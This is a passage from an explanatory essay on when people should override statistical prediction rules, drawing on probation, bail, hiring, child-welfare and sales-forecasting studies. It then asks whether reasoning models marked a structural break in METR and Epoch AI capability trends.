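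Even if supervision caused the whole difference in Georgia, that would not justify the federal overrides. Stricter supervision would then prevent about an eighth of new arrests. If it did the same in the federal system, the people moved from low to high would have had an arrest rate of about 4.8% without it, compared with 4.0% for those who stayed at low. Those moved from moderate to high would have had a rate of 24%, compared with 21% for those who stayed at moderate. The officers would have noticed a little extra risk and reacted as if it were much larger. The two populations differ, so this is only a rough guide to the size of the effect.

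### Overrides that are not forecasts

Some overrides were not meant to improve a forecast. At the time of these studies, federal policy recommended placing people convicted of sex offences at the high level while officers looked into their history, then moving the less dangerous ones down. These overrides made up 45% of the total in the 2020 study. They are a poor test of officers' judgment, because officers often made them before reaching a judgment about the person. Officials later changed the policy, and officers now finish investigating before they assign a level.

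Other overrides reflected officers' workload. In the 2016 study, officers mentioned electronic monitoring in 13% of discretionary overrides and collecting fines or similar payments in 10%. Both take up an officer's time, but neither is obviously a sign that the person will commit a crime.

An officer may also care more about how bad a new crime would be than about how likely it is. In the 2020 study's AUCs, an arrest for shoplifting counts the same as an arrest for rape. Among the people convicted of sex offences in Wormith and colleagues' sample, 44% reoffended in some way, but under 4% committed another sexual offence. Someone who thinks a sexual offence is many times worse than a theft could reasonably want close supervision for a person with a low overall score.

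That argument justifies some overrides that lower the AUC, but it also has to be consistent with the figures for serious crime. Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten looked separately at arrests for violence, including sexual assault. The rate was 0.6% both for people who stayed at low and for those moved from low to high, compared with 8.7% for people who started at high. The original score also predicted violence better than the override did. If the aim is to supervise a whole class of people closely because of the harm they might do, an agency can put that in a written policy without labelling them all as likely to reoffend.

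With these cases set aside, much less evidence remains about officers' forecasts. Even among the discretionary overrides in the 2016 study, officers gave a reason covered by the official policy in 45% of cases. A test of broken-leg cases would need to measure the accuracy of overrides based on a fact that the PCRA leaves out, and neither federal study does this. The studies show that permission to override, as officers used it, made the levels less accurate, but they don't show whether a small number of the overrides were correct.

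### Why people see too many exceptions

One cause is a lack of useful feedback. Dawes and colleagues ask how many clinical psychologists check their forecasts against their clients' lives years later. Probation officers hear about arrests, but they may learn little from them about their overrides. If an officer moves someone to the high level and that person is arrested, the officer seems to have been right. If there is no arrest, the officer can credit the closer supervision. Neither outcome looks like a mistake, so an officer can override for years and grow more confident.

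Hindsight makes this worse, because people who know how a case ended tend to believe they expected it and reshape their memories to fit. After a patient relapses, a clinician who had mild doubts may remember them as a clear warning that the formula missed. Dawes and colleagues recommend careful written records for this reason. Notes made before the outcome is known show how strong the doubts were and how often the clinician had similar doubts about patients who recovered.

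Clinicians also see a skewed sample of people. In their 1989 article, Dawes, Faust and Meehl imagined a clinician who finds slightly abnormal brain-wave recordings in about half of the delinquent adolescents referred for testing. The clinician may start to treat such recordings as a sign of delinquency. But if half of other adolescents have them too, the recordings are useless for telling the two groups apart. A clinician who tests only delinquents cannot find this out, and may override a formula because of a fact that should not change the forecast.

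Vivid cases have a similar effect. Of the 20,439 people whom the PCRA classified as low risk in the 2016 study, about 120 were arrested for violence within a year. Officers are likely to remember those cases and tell each other about them, but not the other 20,300. When a new person resembles one of the 120, it feels like a warning, even if hundreds of people without such an arrest shared the same features. Detail adds to the effect. Cohen and colleagues found that officers wrote long accounts of people's mental health problems to justify discretionary overrides, although the official policy already covered severe mental illness.

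Expertise does not reliably protect against any of this, because someone who knows more can think of more reasons why a case is special. The baseball experts knew about batting averages and famous seasons, and they used the rule less than people without that knowledge.

Fear of blame probably explains why probation officers nearly always override upwards, which none of these causes can explain. If someone at the low level commits a serious crime, the officer may have to explain why nobody was watching more closely, but an officer who visits a harmless person three times a month instead of once will seldom have to justify the extra visits.

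## Overrides that help, and rules for permitting them

Federal probation officers' overrides made their rule less accurate on average, but a few people may still override well. They would need information the rule lacks and the skill to tell which parts of it matter. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) looked for such people among bail judges, who decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail.

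### How to score a bail judge

The 2023 working paper by Angelova and colleagues covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges heard in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report with an algorithm's recommendation. The algorithm added up points for facts such as age, earlier convictions and pending charges. It recommended detention for the 16% of defendants with the highest risk scores for a new arrest, and release for everyone else. Judges could override it for any reason, and they overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

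The law allowed these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ended. That makes their success easier to measure than a probation officer's. But a judge may accept the algorithm's forecasts and still overrule it, because the judge wants to release more people than it recommends. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 80% with the lowest scores. If the defendants the judge released had less misconduct than that, the judge had chosen better than the algorithm.

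The records, however, show misconduct only among people whom a judge released. The algorithm's 80% includes some people whom the judge kept in jail, and nobody knows how they would have behaved outside. If the judge was right that they were dangerous, leaving them out would make the algorithm look safer than it was. Because of this selection problem, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0%, if all the detained people would have misbehaved, to 98%, if none would have.

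The court's rota offered a way round the problem, because judges worked rotating shifts and it was close to chance which judge heard which case among people arrested at about the same time. Each judge therefore saw a similar mix of defendants, but some released nearly all of them and others far fewer. For defendants at or below a given score, Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among those released. They then drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. The line's height there estimates what the misconduct rate would have been if judges had released everyone with that score or a lower one. The estimate was 14.7% for all defendants and 13.8% for those the algorithm recommended releasing. They repeated this for other scores to estimate the misconduct rate that would have resulted from following the algorithm at each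 judge's release rate.

Misconduct rates among defendants released by the judges were on average 2.4 percentage points higher than under the algorithm, in a court where 15.9% of released defendants misbehaved. After an adjustment for chance variation, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did worse than a lottery that released the same share of defendants. The abstract that Angelova and colleagues published in the *Review of Economic Studies* gives the 90% and 10% figures, but not the 70% or the 2.4 points, and describes most judges' overrides as no better than random.

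The comparison with a lottery is the most surprising result and the least certain. A lottery would release people of average risk, so its misconduct rate would be about 14.7% at any release rate. The judges' rate was 15.9%, which would mean that the people they released were slightly riskier than the people they detained. But the 14.7% comes from extending a line beyond most of the data, and the share of judges who did worse than a lottery could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all. The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is firmer. The share was at least 87% with a method that relied less on extending the line, and 91% when Angelova and colleagues weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. It was 95% against a more sophisticated algorithm.

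### What the better judges noticed

To see what set the better judges apart, Angelova and colleagues put the judges who had at least a 90% probability of being worse than the algorithm in one group and everyone else in a second. The first group's misconduct rate was 3.5 points higher than the algorithm's. The second group's was 1.5 points lower, although that group probably includes some judges who were no better than the algorithm.

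The better judges overrode the rule at least as often as the others. They were no more experienced and no more likely to have a law degree. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, and no other background clearly mattered.

Both groups also used the facts in the algorithm in much the same way. Angelova and colleagues built models that predicted each group's decisions from those facts alone, and the two models performed almost equally well, both slightly worse than the algorithm. The better judges' decisions led to less misconduct by defendants than the model of those decisions did, and the other judges' decisions led to more. In the older research that Dawes and colleagues described, only the part of a judgment that a simple model can reproduce was accurate. The better judges are an exception, probably because they made good use of facts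 that the algorithm leaves out.

The weaker judges were especially reluctant to release people whose court reports showed no telephone or an address in another state, although neither fact is a strong predictor of misconduct. They were more willing than the better judges to release people accused of violence against an adult, or people about whom a court officer had noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a victim, even though both facts predicted misconduct. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better judges reported giving more weight to mental health, drug use and money, and the others to race.

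Hardly any of this resembles a broken leg, because drug use and mental illness are common among defendants and neither makes misconduct nearly certain. The better judges seem to have gained their advantage from ordinary predictors that the algorithm lacked but its designers could add.

Some of the better judges' advantage may have come from the release conditions they set rather than from better prediction. For defendants with the same score, they were 9 percentage points more likely to set conditions about drugs or alcohol and 13 points more likely to require supervision, while the weaker judges were 10 points more likely to demand money bail. Treatment and supervision may have prevented some misconduct, and the misconduct rates cannot separate that effect from the effect of better prediction.

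Angelova and colleagues also studied how judges reacted to occasional shocking cases that gave them almost no information about later ones. In these cases, the defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime, such as homicide or rape, while on pretrial release, usually granted by a different judge. Over the next four shifts, the share of other defendants these judges released fell by 5.4 percentage points, then returned to normal. The fall was 10 points for non-white defendants and less than 1 point for white ones. Misconduct among the people released hardly changed, so the extra caution does not seem to have picked out dangerous people.

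This reaction seems to have come from the weaker judges, whose release rate fell by 5.6 points while the better judges' rate barely moved. With so few judges, the difference between the groups is just short of statistical significance. Still, it fits the results on telephones and addresses, where the weaker judges also responded to something noticeable that had little to do with the defendant's risk.

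### Hiring, child welfare and sales

Managers in other fields also have private information, and the results are more varied. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that filled low-skilled service jobs and had begun using an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but could hire anyone they liked. Employees in these jobs often leave within months, after weeks of paid training, so the researchers judged hires mainly by how long they stayed. In the 2017 version of the study, Hoffman and colleagues estimate that people hired after the firms introduced the test stayed about 25% longer.

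They counted an exception for each pair of applicants in which a manager hired the lower-rated one and passed over the higher-rated one, then divided the total by the largest number possible. Suppose a manager with ten green and five yellow applicants hires two greens and one yellow. The yellow was hired ahead of the eight remaining greens, which makes eight exceptions. Hiring three yellows would have made the maximum of 30, so the manager's exception rate is 27%. The average across all applicant groups was 22%.

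Managers who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something useful, these workers should have been better hires. At the firms that measured output, there was no sign that they were more productive. The data do not include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined cannot be distinguished from one who ignored the test. The study also compares managers rather than individual decisions, so some exceptions may have been good.

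Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better in unusual circumstances. They decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that turns administrative records into a risk score from 1 to 20. A technical fault caused some of the records to reach the tool as zeros, so some scores were wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) later compared the scores workers saw with the scores they should have seen.

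Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, but only about 30% of the rest. The results supported these choices, since more than half of the underrated cases they investigated led the county to offer the family services, compared with 15% of the others. Workers were worse at noticing scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale, where the tool marked some calls for mandatory investigation and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close them. Workers investigated 66% of all marked calls and 57% of those marked by mistake.

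The workers' private information was often the correct version of facts the tool was supposed to use. They could hear the call and look up the family's history themselves. They were like the officer who corrects a prisoner's age, except that nobody had told them about the fault. Most comparisons between people and rules leave out this benefit of human review because they assume the rule works as designed. The study does not show that the workers could improve on correct scores. All of them had learned to judge calls before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people trained with it would look at the records as carefully.

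The results are most evenly split in sales forecasting. In many companies a computer predicts demand for each product, and a planner then adjusts the forecast, perhaps to account for a coming promotion that the computer has no data about. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, combined about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies. The planners' adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products, and the results varied across datasets.

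Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, found that raising a forecast was much less likely to improve it than lowering it, which suggests that planners were too optimistic. In a talk on the later research, Fildes and Goodwin mention planners who adjust a forecast because the previous one was badly wrong. A large error may mean that something has changed, but it may equally be bad luck that will not recur.

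Planners have an advantage over judges and probation officers because they soon learn how much of every product customers bought, whether the planners raised or lowered the forecast. This may help explain why their overrides do better, although the studies did not test it.

### When a person's knowledge is worth having

Letting people override a statistical rule usually reduces accuracy. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, cite an analysis of 106 studies by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. An organisation that wants to keep the useful overrides therefore has to decide when to let its staff make the decision.

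According to Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, an organisation gains from letting a person decide only if the person's information could point either way and the organisation would agree with the person's choice in both cases. Suppose a county wants to investigate any family with a risk above 30%, but a worker who finds investigations burdensome acts only above 50%. The tool estimates one family's risk at 40%. If the worker's knowledge would move the risk to either 20% or 60%, the two would agree each time, and the county should let the worker decide. If it would move the risk only to 35% or 45%, the worker would never investigate and the county always would, so the county should keep the decision.

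Private information therefore justifies letting a person override the rule only if it is strong compared with the gap between their aims and the organisation's. Xu also proves that an organisation can end up worse off when a person with different aims becomes better informed. The proof assumes that the organisation knows the person's aims and how good their information is, but in practice the organisation has to learn both from the person's record.

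### Keeping score

In his 1954 book, Meehl proposed keeping such a record. Clinicians who reject a formula's forecast often say that the case is different or that they feel surer than usual. Meehl suggested studying how often they are right when they say so. If they still do worse than the formula in those cases, others should ignore the claim. This treats the clinician's confidence as another predictor whose value anyone can check.

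For this to work, people must write down their forecast and their confidence before the outcome is known. An agency might then find that overrides marked "certain" are right 80% of the time and those marked "fairly sure" only 40%. It could decide to allow only the "certain" ones. People whose confidence is unrelated to their accuracy can't tell which exceptions to make.

The bail study offers some support. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half and found that performance in the two halves had a correlation of .64 after allowing for noise. Skill at overriding therefore seems to last, and Meehl had wanted someone to establish this for clinicians.

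It takes a long time to detect a modest skill at overriding. If 60% of an officer's overrides are right, about 150 are needed for an 80% chance of showing that the officer does better than a coin toss. At 20 overrides a year, that takes more than seven years. Skill is much quicker to detect when the overrides are for genuine broken legs. If 95% of them are right, ten are usually enough, because someone who was guessing would get nine or more right only about 1% of the time.

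The selection problem can also make the record unreliable, because a judge who wrongly detains someone never learns of the mistake. Angelova and colleagues could get around this only by combining the cases of many judges, and they still considered their estimates too imprecise to assess any one judge reliably.

### Reasons, approval and lists

Many agencies require a written reason and a supervisor's approval for each override. This creates a record and discourages casual overrides, but there is little evidence that it prevents bad ones. Federal probation officers needed both a written reason and approval, and their overrides still made the risk levels less accurate. In the bail study, court officers could recommend an override to the judge if a supervisor agreed. They did so in about 8% of cases, and nearly always asked for a harsher decision than the algorithm's. In Allegheny County, workers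 closed a third of the calls that the tool had marked for mandatory investigation, even though each closure needed approval.

A supervisor who reads the same file and also fears blame may be alarmed by the same details. The supervisor also sees only the cases where someone wants to override the rule. Approval would probably work better if the person requesting the override had to report how often the same reason had proved right before, but that again requires a record of results.

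Requiring staff to justify overrides in writing can also lead them to hide overrides. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, interviewed staff who carry out pretrial risk assessments in Virginia, where officers must justify an override to the court in writing. Many admitted that they also influenced the result informally, by changing what went into the assessment. Some items are open to interpretation. For example, one asks whether the defendant is employed, and an officer told Riley that 20 hours of work a week should count whether or not the person pays tax on it. That reading may be sensible, but if officers choose the reading that gives the score they want, the override goes unrecorded, and anyone who later refits the rule will use distorted data.

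Greater public accountability does not necessarily help either. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. The judges returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases with and without a recommendation to the judge. Recommending leniency raised the number of lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30% to 40%, perhaps because judges expected less blame when they followed advice. An agency can therefore reduce overrides by changing who takes the blame, without improving anyone's judgment.

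Another approach is to list the valid exceptions in advance. Staff can then argue only about whether a case fits the list, and each entry applies to enough people for researchers to test it. But an entry may describe a worrying kind of person rather than a fact that makes the forecast wrong. The federal list included everyone convicted of a sex offence, and applying it removed nearly all the accuracy of the original levels for that group.

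The aggravating factors in the bail reports were a better list. Officers noted one in about 10% of cases, and these defendants did have higher rates of later misconduct, but the weaker judges gave the factors too little weight. Once a factor has been shown to predict outcomes, it is safer to add it to the rule, which gives it the same weight in every case. A list for people to use is most helpful for facts that are too rare to test, and those are the hardest to think of in advance.

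### Limits on how many and how much

An agency could instead limit how many overrides each person may make. Some limit makes sense because someone who overrides more than twice as often as the rule errs will lower the hit rate. The hiring study also supports a limit, since the managers who made the most exceptions had the worst results. Hoffman and colleagues mention the economist Alex Frankel, who showed that under certain conditions a firm does best to cap the number of exceptions.

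But a cap helps only if people give up their weakest exceptions first. If their confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy, a cap reduces the harm in proportion to the drop in overrides but does not turn a loss into a gain. In the bail study, the better judges overrode the algorithm as often as the others, so a cap for everyone would have stopped some of their good decisions along with their colleagues' bad ones. People may also treat the cap as a quota and use up what remains at the end of the month.

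Another rule for numerical forecasts is to limit the size of each change. This prevents the worst mistakes, because the penalty for an error grows with its square, but it also stops people from fully correcting the forecast in the clearest exceptions. If nobody may change a forecast by more than ten percentage points, the forecast will still give the professor in the hip cast an 80% chance of going to the cinema. Such a limit suits work in which real broken-leg cases are rare and most adjustments reflect mild impressions.

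A limit could also apply in only one direction. Sales planners do better when they lower a forecast than when they raise one, and the few downward overrides in the federal probation data had better results than the upward ones. A company might let planners lower forecasts freely and ask for evidence before they raise one. This rule would target a known bias, but planners could respond by arguing for higher figures earlier, in the data the computer uses.

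### Putting the judgment into the rule

The person's opinion can itself become an item in the rule. For a numerical forecast, the simplest version is

final forecast = rule's forecast + c × (person's forecast − rule's forecast)

where past cases determine c. If people's changes have usually been right in full, c is close to 1. If they have been worthless, it is close to 0. Suppose the computer predicts sales of 1,000 and the planner raises this to 1,300. If sales have typically moved only a third of the way towards the planner's figure, c is one third and the final forecast is 1,100. Upward and downward changes can each have their own value of c, and so can changes made with high and low confidence.

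This approach uses the planner's knowledge without trusting the planner to judge how much it matters, much as Wittman's scale used the impressions of psychiatric staff. Fildes and colleagues developed models to remove the biases they had found in planners' adjustments. Baecke, De Baets and Vanderheyden (2017), in *Investigating the added value of integrating human judgement into statistical demand forecasting*, examined how to combine human judgement and statistical forecasts within one system.

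The weakness is that c is an average, so the system gives a rare, decisive fact too little weight, treating it the same as a hunch. If a planner learns that a factory has burnt down and enters a very low forecast, the system moves only a third of the way towards it. The planner may also learn how the system works and enter 1,900 in order to get 1,300. After that, c no longer measures what it did, and someone has to estimate it again. A separate route for facts that anyone can verify, such as the fire, would solve the first problem but not the second.

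Guo and Spiess suggest an algorithm that picks out a few facts about each case, especially surprising ones, for the person to consider, without making a recommendation. They tested this on data for about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St Paul, with a simulated person who had to infer the likely values of the hidden facts. Choosing ten facts separately for each home reduced the person's losses by more than half, compared with always showing the same ten. It also did better than showing everything, because the simulated person could misread the full set. The test included no real decision-makers, so it does not show that people would spot more genuine exceptions.

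### Discretion for people with a good record

If some people override well and most do not, an organisation could permit overrides only by those who do. In the bail study, misconduct was 1.5 points below the algorithm's under the better group of judges, 3.5 points above it under the other group, and 2.4 points above it on average, which implies that the better group heard about a fifth of the cases. If every judge had followed the algorithm's ranking, misconduct would have fallen by 2.4 points. Letting the better judges keep their discretion would have reduced it by only about another third of a point.

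Most of the benefit would therefore come from withdrawing permission to override from the people who use it badly. The extra third of a point still matters in a court that hears thousands of cases a year, but it may be an overestimate, because Angelova and colleagues used the same results to choose the better group and to measure its performance. A court that selected judges by their past results would wrongly include some who had just been lucky.

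Permission to override should depend on a judge's results rather than credentials. Neither experience nor legal training identified the better judges, and excluding former police officers would still leave many weak judges with permission to override. A good record in one task is also weak evidence of skill in another, since a judge who understands drug use among defendants may have no special knowledge of fraud.

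New staff have no track record, and they cannot build one if they are not allowed to override the rule. One solution is to have them write down the overrides they would make while the agency follows the rule. When the rule recommends release and a newcomer would have detained the defendant, the agency releases the defendant and finds out who was right. A harsh override would normally hide that outcome. When the rule recommends detention and the newcomer would have released the defendant, the agency cannot find out who was right unless it is willing to release some of these defendants.

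## Reasoning models as a broken leg for AI trend forecasts

A court hears thousands of bail cases, so it can eventually find out whether a judge overrides well. People who forecast AI progress by extending past trends usually have one series of measurements, and far fewer chances to learn from their exceptions. They got a possible reason to set a trend aside in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. The training relies largely on reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for results, such as a correct answer, instead of teaching it to imitate human text.

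### Two trend models

A trend model is a curve fitted to past measurements of AI progress and extended into the future. One of the best known comes from METR, a research non-profit, and tracks a measure called the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced this measure, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that an AI model has a given chance, usually 50%, of completing.

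METR first times skilled people on software tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, an average suited to quantities that differ by multiples. The current set has 228 tasks. For 29% of them METR lacked usable timings and relied on an expert's figure, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Each AI model then attempts the tasks several times, and METR fits a curve to its results. If p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, the curve is

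log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂ t

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, and β sets how fast those odds fall as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures task difficulty, not how long the model can work unattended. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

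To get a trend, METR takes the models that set a record and fits a straight line to the logarithm of their horizons:

log₂ h = a + b × (release date)

With dates in months, the horizon h doubles every 1/b months. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling about every seven months since 2019.

Choosing where to start the trend line is a version of the reference class problem. Starting in 2023 instead of 2019 leaves fewer models to fit, but they are more like the next one. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of AI coding agents and the economics of software, fits both lines. It leaves out models with horizons above 16 hours, a range in which METR considers measurements unreliable with its current tasks.

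The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a broader measure, the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks, and most are useful for only a few years, because early models fail nearly everything and later ones get nearly everything right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method for combining them, which jointly estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on one scale. The units are arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released by Anthropic in June 2024, has 130 points, and GPT-5 has 150. Epoch then fits straight lines to the scores of record-setting models. The ECI covers more kinds of work than the time horizon, but its points are harder to interpret than hours.

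### One series instead of many people

The sociologist's equation still worked for everyone except the professor with the broken leg. A trend model, however, forecasts a single series, so if a new training method changes how fast AI models improve, it affects every later point. This is a structural break, a lasting change in the process behind a series of measurements, after which a curve fitted to the earlier data no longer fits.

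A structural break is more like a change in the population than a broken leg, and as with a changed population, the remedy is to test for the break and refit. The test Dawes and colleagues proposed for a changed population can be used here by treating models trained with the new method as the cases after the change. It can show separately whether the method brought a jump and whether it made later progress faster.

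Suppose the best model has a one-hour horizon today. In 18 months, the horizon will be about 6 hours if it doubles every seven months and about 23 hours if it doubles every four. If a new method doubles the horizon immediately and it then goes back to doubling every seven months, it will be about 12 hours.

| Months from now | Doubling every 7 months | Immediate doubling, then every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
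|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.8 hours | 3.6 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 9 | 2.4 hours | 4.9 hours | 4.8 hours |
| 12 | 3.3 hours | 6.6 hours | 8 hours |
| 18 | 5.9 hours | 11.9 hours | 22.6 hours |
| 24 | 10.8 hours | 21.5 hours | 64 hours |

A single jump and a lasting acceleration lead to almost the same horizon after nine months, but after two years the horizons differ by a factor of three. A forecaster who sees a surprisingly good model therefore has to decide whether it reflects a jump or an acceleration, and early data may not help much.

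A mistaken override also does more damage here than in the professor's case, where it gets only one evening wrong. A forecaster who switches to four-month doublings when the true figure is still seven months will be nearly four times too high after 18 months and six times too high after two years, and the error will keep growing until they refit the line.

### What a trend already includes

Since 2019, developers have trained models on far more text with far more computing power, and have begun training them on people's ratings of their answers. Users also found that models did better when told to write out their steps. A trend fitted across those years already includes the average effect of such inventions. A forecaster who speeds up the trend for every promising new method makes the same mistake as the parole officer who counts a man's unemployment twice. A new method justifies an exception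 to the trend only if its effect is unlike that of the inventions before it.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, formalize this idea. They suppose that each technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then hardly at all, and that overall capability is the product of these curves. They prove that if the curves start at regular intervals, the product grows roughly exponentially, at a gradually falling rate, until the last curve levels off. On this view, the original capabilities of language models had begun to level off by late 2024, and reasoning training took over as the source of growth. If so, extrapolating METR's trend amounts to forecasting that breakthroughs will keep coming.

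If that is right, a forecaster who extends the trend should already expect breakthroughs, and a long spell without one would be the exception. A method can therefore be extremely important without being a reason to depart from the trend. Reasoning models, for example, may have kept progress on trend when it would otherwise have slowed badly.

### Eight curves and four measures

A close overall fit cannot show whether reasoning models did more than continue the trend. METR's single trend line accounts for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, even though it covers models from before and after September 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) used a more demanding test.

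Epoch took four measures of progress: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, another had a single bend at whatever point best fit the data, and a third used separate lines for reasoning models and all other models. The other five steepened smoothly, ranging from a curve that barely accelerates to one that reaches infinity on a definite date.

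Flexible curves nearly always fit old data better, so Epoch scored the curves on data not used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the early models, measured the curve's prediction errors for later ones, then added one more model and repeated this. Epoch had chosen in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months. Its main conclusions held when it selected the models in different ways.

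Three of the four measures had sped up compared with a steady trend from 2023. Across these three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models did best. The line for reasoning models started higher and was about two to three times as steep. But several smoothly steepening curves also did well for each measure, so the results support an acceleration much more firmly than any particular growth rate.

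WeirdML showed no acceleration, and the plain straight line predicted it best. Epoch suggests this is because the benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent training has not targeted those conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before the reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a change.

An update by Epoch AI, with data from September 2026, found that the best reasoning models had gained 14 points a year on the ECI, compared with 6 for other models. The two lines it published imply a jump of about 4.7 points in September 2024, or roughly nine months of progress at the old rate. The old line would have reached about 144 by June 2026, when the record was 162.5. That error of more than 18 points is almost as large as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

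### A break that seems to come before its cause

In an earlier analysis of the ECI, Epoch AI estimated the date of the change from the data. It fitted two lines that had to meet at a bend, tried 5,000 possible dates for the bend and kept the one that fit best, 8 April 2024. Progress went from about 8 points a year before that date to 15 after it. The first reasoning models appeared five months later, after the end of Epoch's 90% interval for the date, which runs from March 2023 to August 2024. For METR's time horizon, the same approach put the change in October 2024.

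The early date may come partly from the method, because two lines that have to meet cannot represent a jump. If capability jumps in September and then climbs faster, the best fit with two connected lines starts the steeper climb some months too early. Epoch's later pair of separate lines shows the size of this effect. The line for reasoning models, extended backwards, crosses the other line in early February 2024, when there were no reasoning models. A bend in April is therefore about what one would expect from a jump in September.

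But Epoch's scores also contain evidence that something had changed earlier. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and almost a year later the best score had risen by only 0.3 points. Over the following year, the best score among non-reasoning models rose by 11 points, to 137.6 for GPT-4.5 in February 2025, which is not far below the pace of the reasoning models. The small gain in the first year depends heavily on GPT-4's score, whose true value could plausibly be anywhere from 121 to 130, but the larger gain in the second year does not.

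Epoch warns that "reasoning" is a convenient label for several changes that arrived within a few months of each other. Developers used more reinforcement learning, and models used more computing power to answer each question and wrote out long chains of reasoning. Some of these changes could have helped models that nobody called reasoning models. For simplicity, Epoch's update also counts every model released after GPT-4.5 (February 2025) as a reasoning model, so anything else that has sped up progress since then adds to the apparent effect of reasoning.

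The cause matters to a forecaster because it affects how long the faster trend will last. For instance, the computing power used per answer can grow quickly while it is cheap, but that growth must slow once the computing becomes expensive.

### Whether the measures bend on their own

People who look for a bend in a short, noisy series will often find one. When Ho and colleagues tested a method for detecting accelerations on artificial data, it raised many false alarms. Epoch's bend in the ECI rests on 17 record-setting models. In about 80% of Epoch's resamples of the data, two lines scored better than one on a criterion that penalizes extra parameters. This is decent evidence but well short of certainty, and the later test on unseen data strengthens it beyond what the bend alone could show.

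An uneven difficulty scale could also create a bend in the trend. Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. They found that it does over most of the range, but that tasks taking humans 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI models. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 5 minutes in 2023, and the best models of October 2024 had horizons of about 30 minutes, so most of the progress made just before and during the supposed break fell within this range.

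This affects the units more than the trend. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's capability without converting it to human time, and after rescaling, these estimates nearly matched METR's published horizons. METR's figures therefore seem to track capability well, even where "minutes" is a misleading name for what they measure. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that tasks longer than the present ones may bring new flat or steep stretches, which could cause a future bend in METR's line.

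The timing of the human workers is another source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend while allowing for failed attempts, tasks with few attempts and tasks that nobody completed. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because multiplying every horizon by the same amount doesn't affect how fast they double. The analysis could not test whether METR's harder tasks went to more skilled people, which would change the doubling time.

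The most important limit is that the three measures on which progress sped up draw mostly on mathematics and programming. Computers can check answers in both fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, and AI companies have deliberately worked on them. Epoch accepts that progress may not have sped up in work that is harder to check. The evidence for a break is therefore fairly strong for mathematics and code but weak for AI in general.

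### What a forecaster could have known at the time

Epoch published its comparison 19 months after the first reasoning models came out. Forecasters could not have used its winning curve as a warning in September 2024, because a separate line for reasoning models needs at least two of them to have a slope. They also had no METR trend or ECI to override, since METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025 and the paper behind the ECI came out later that year.

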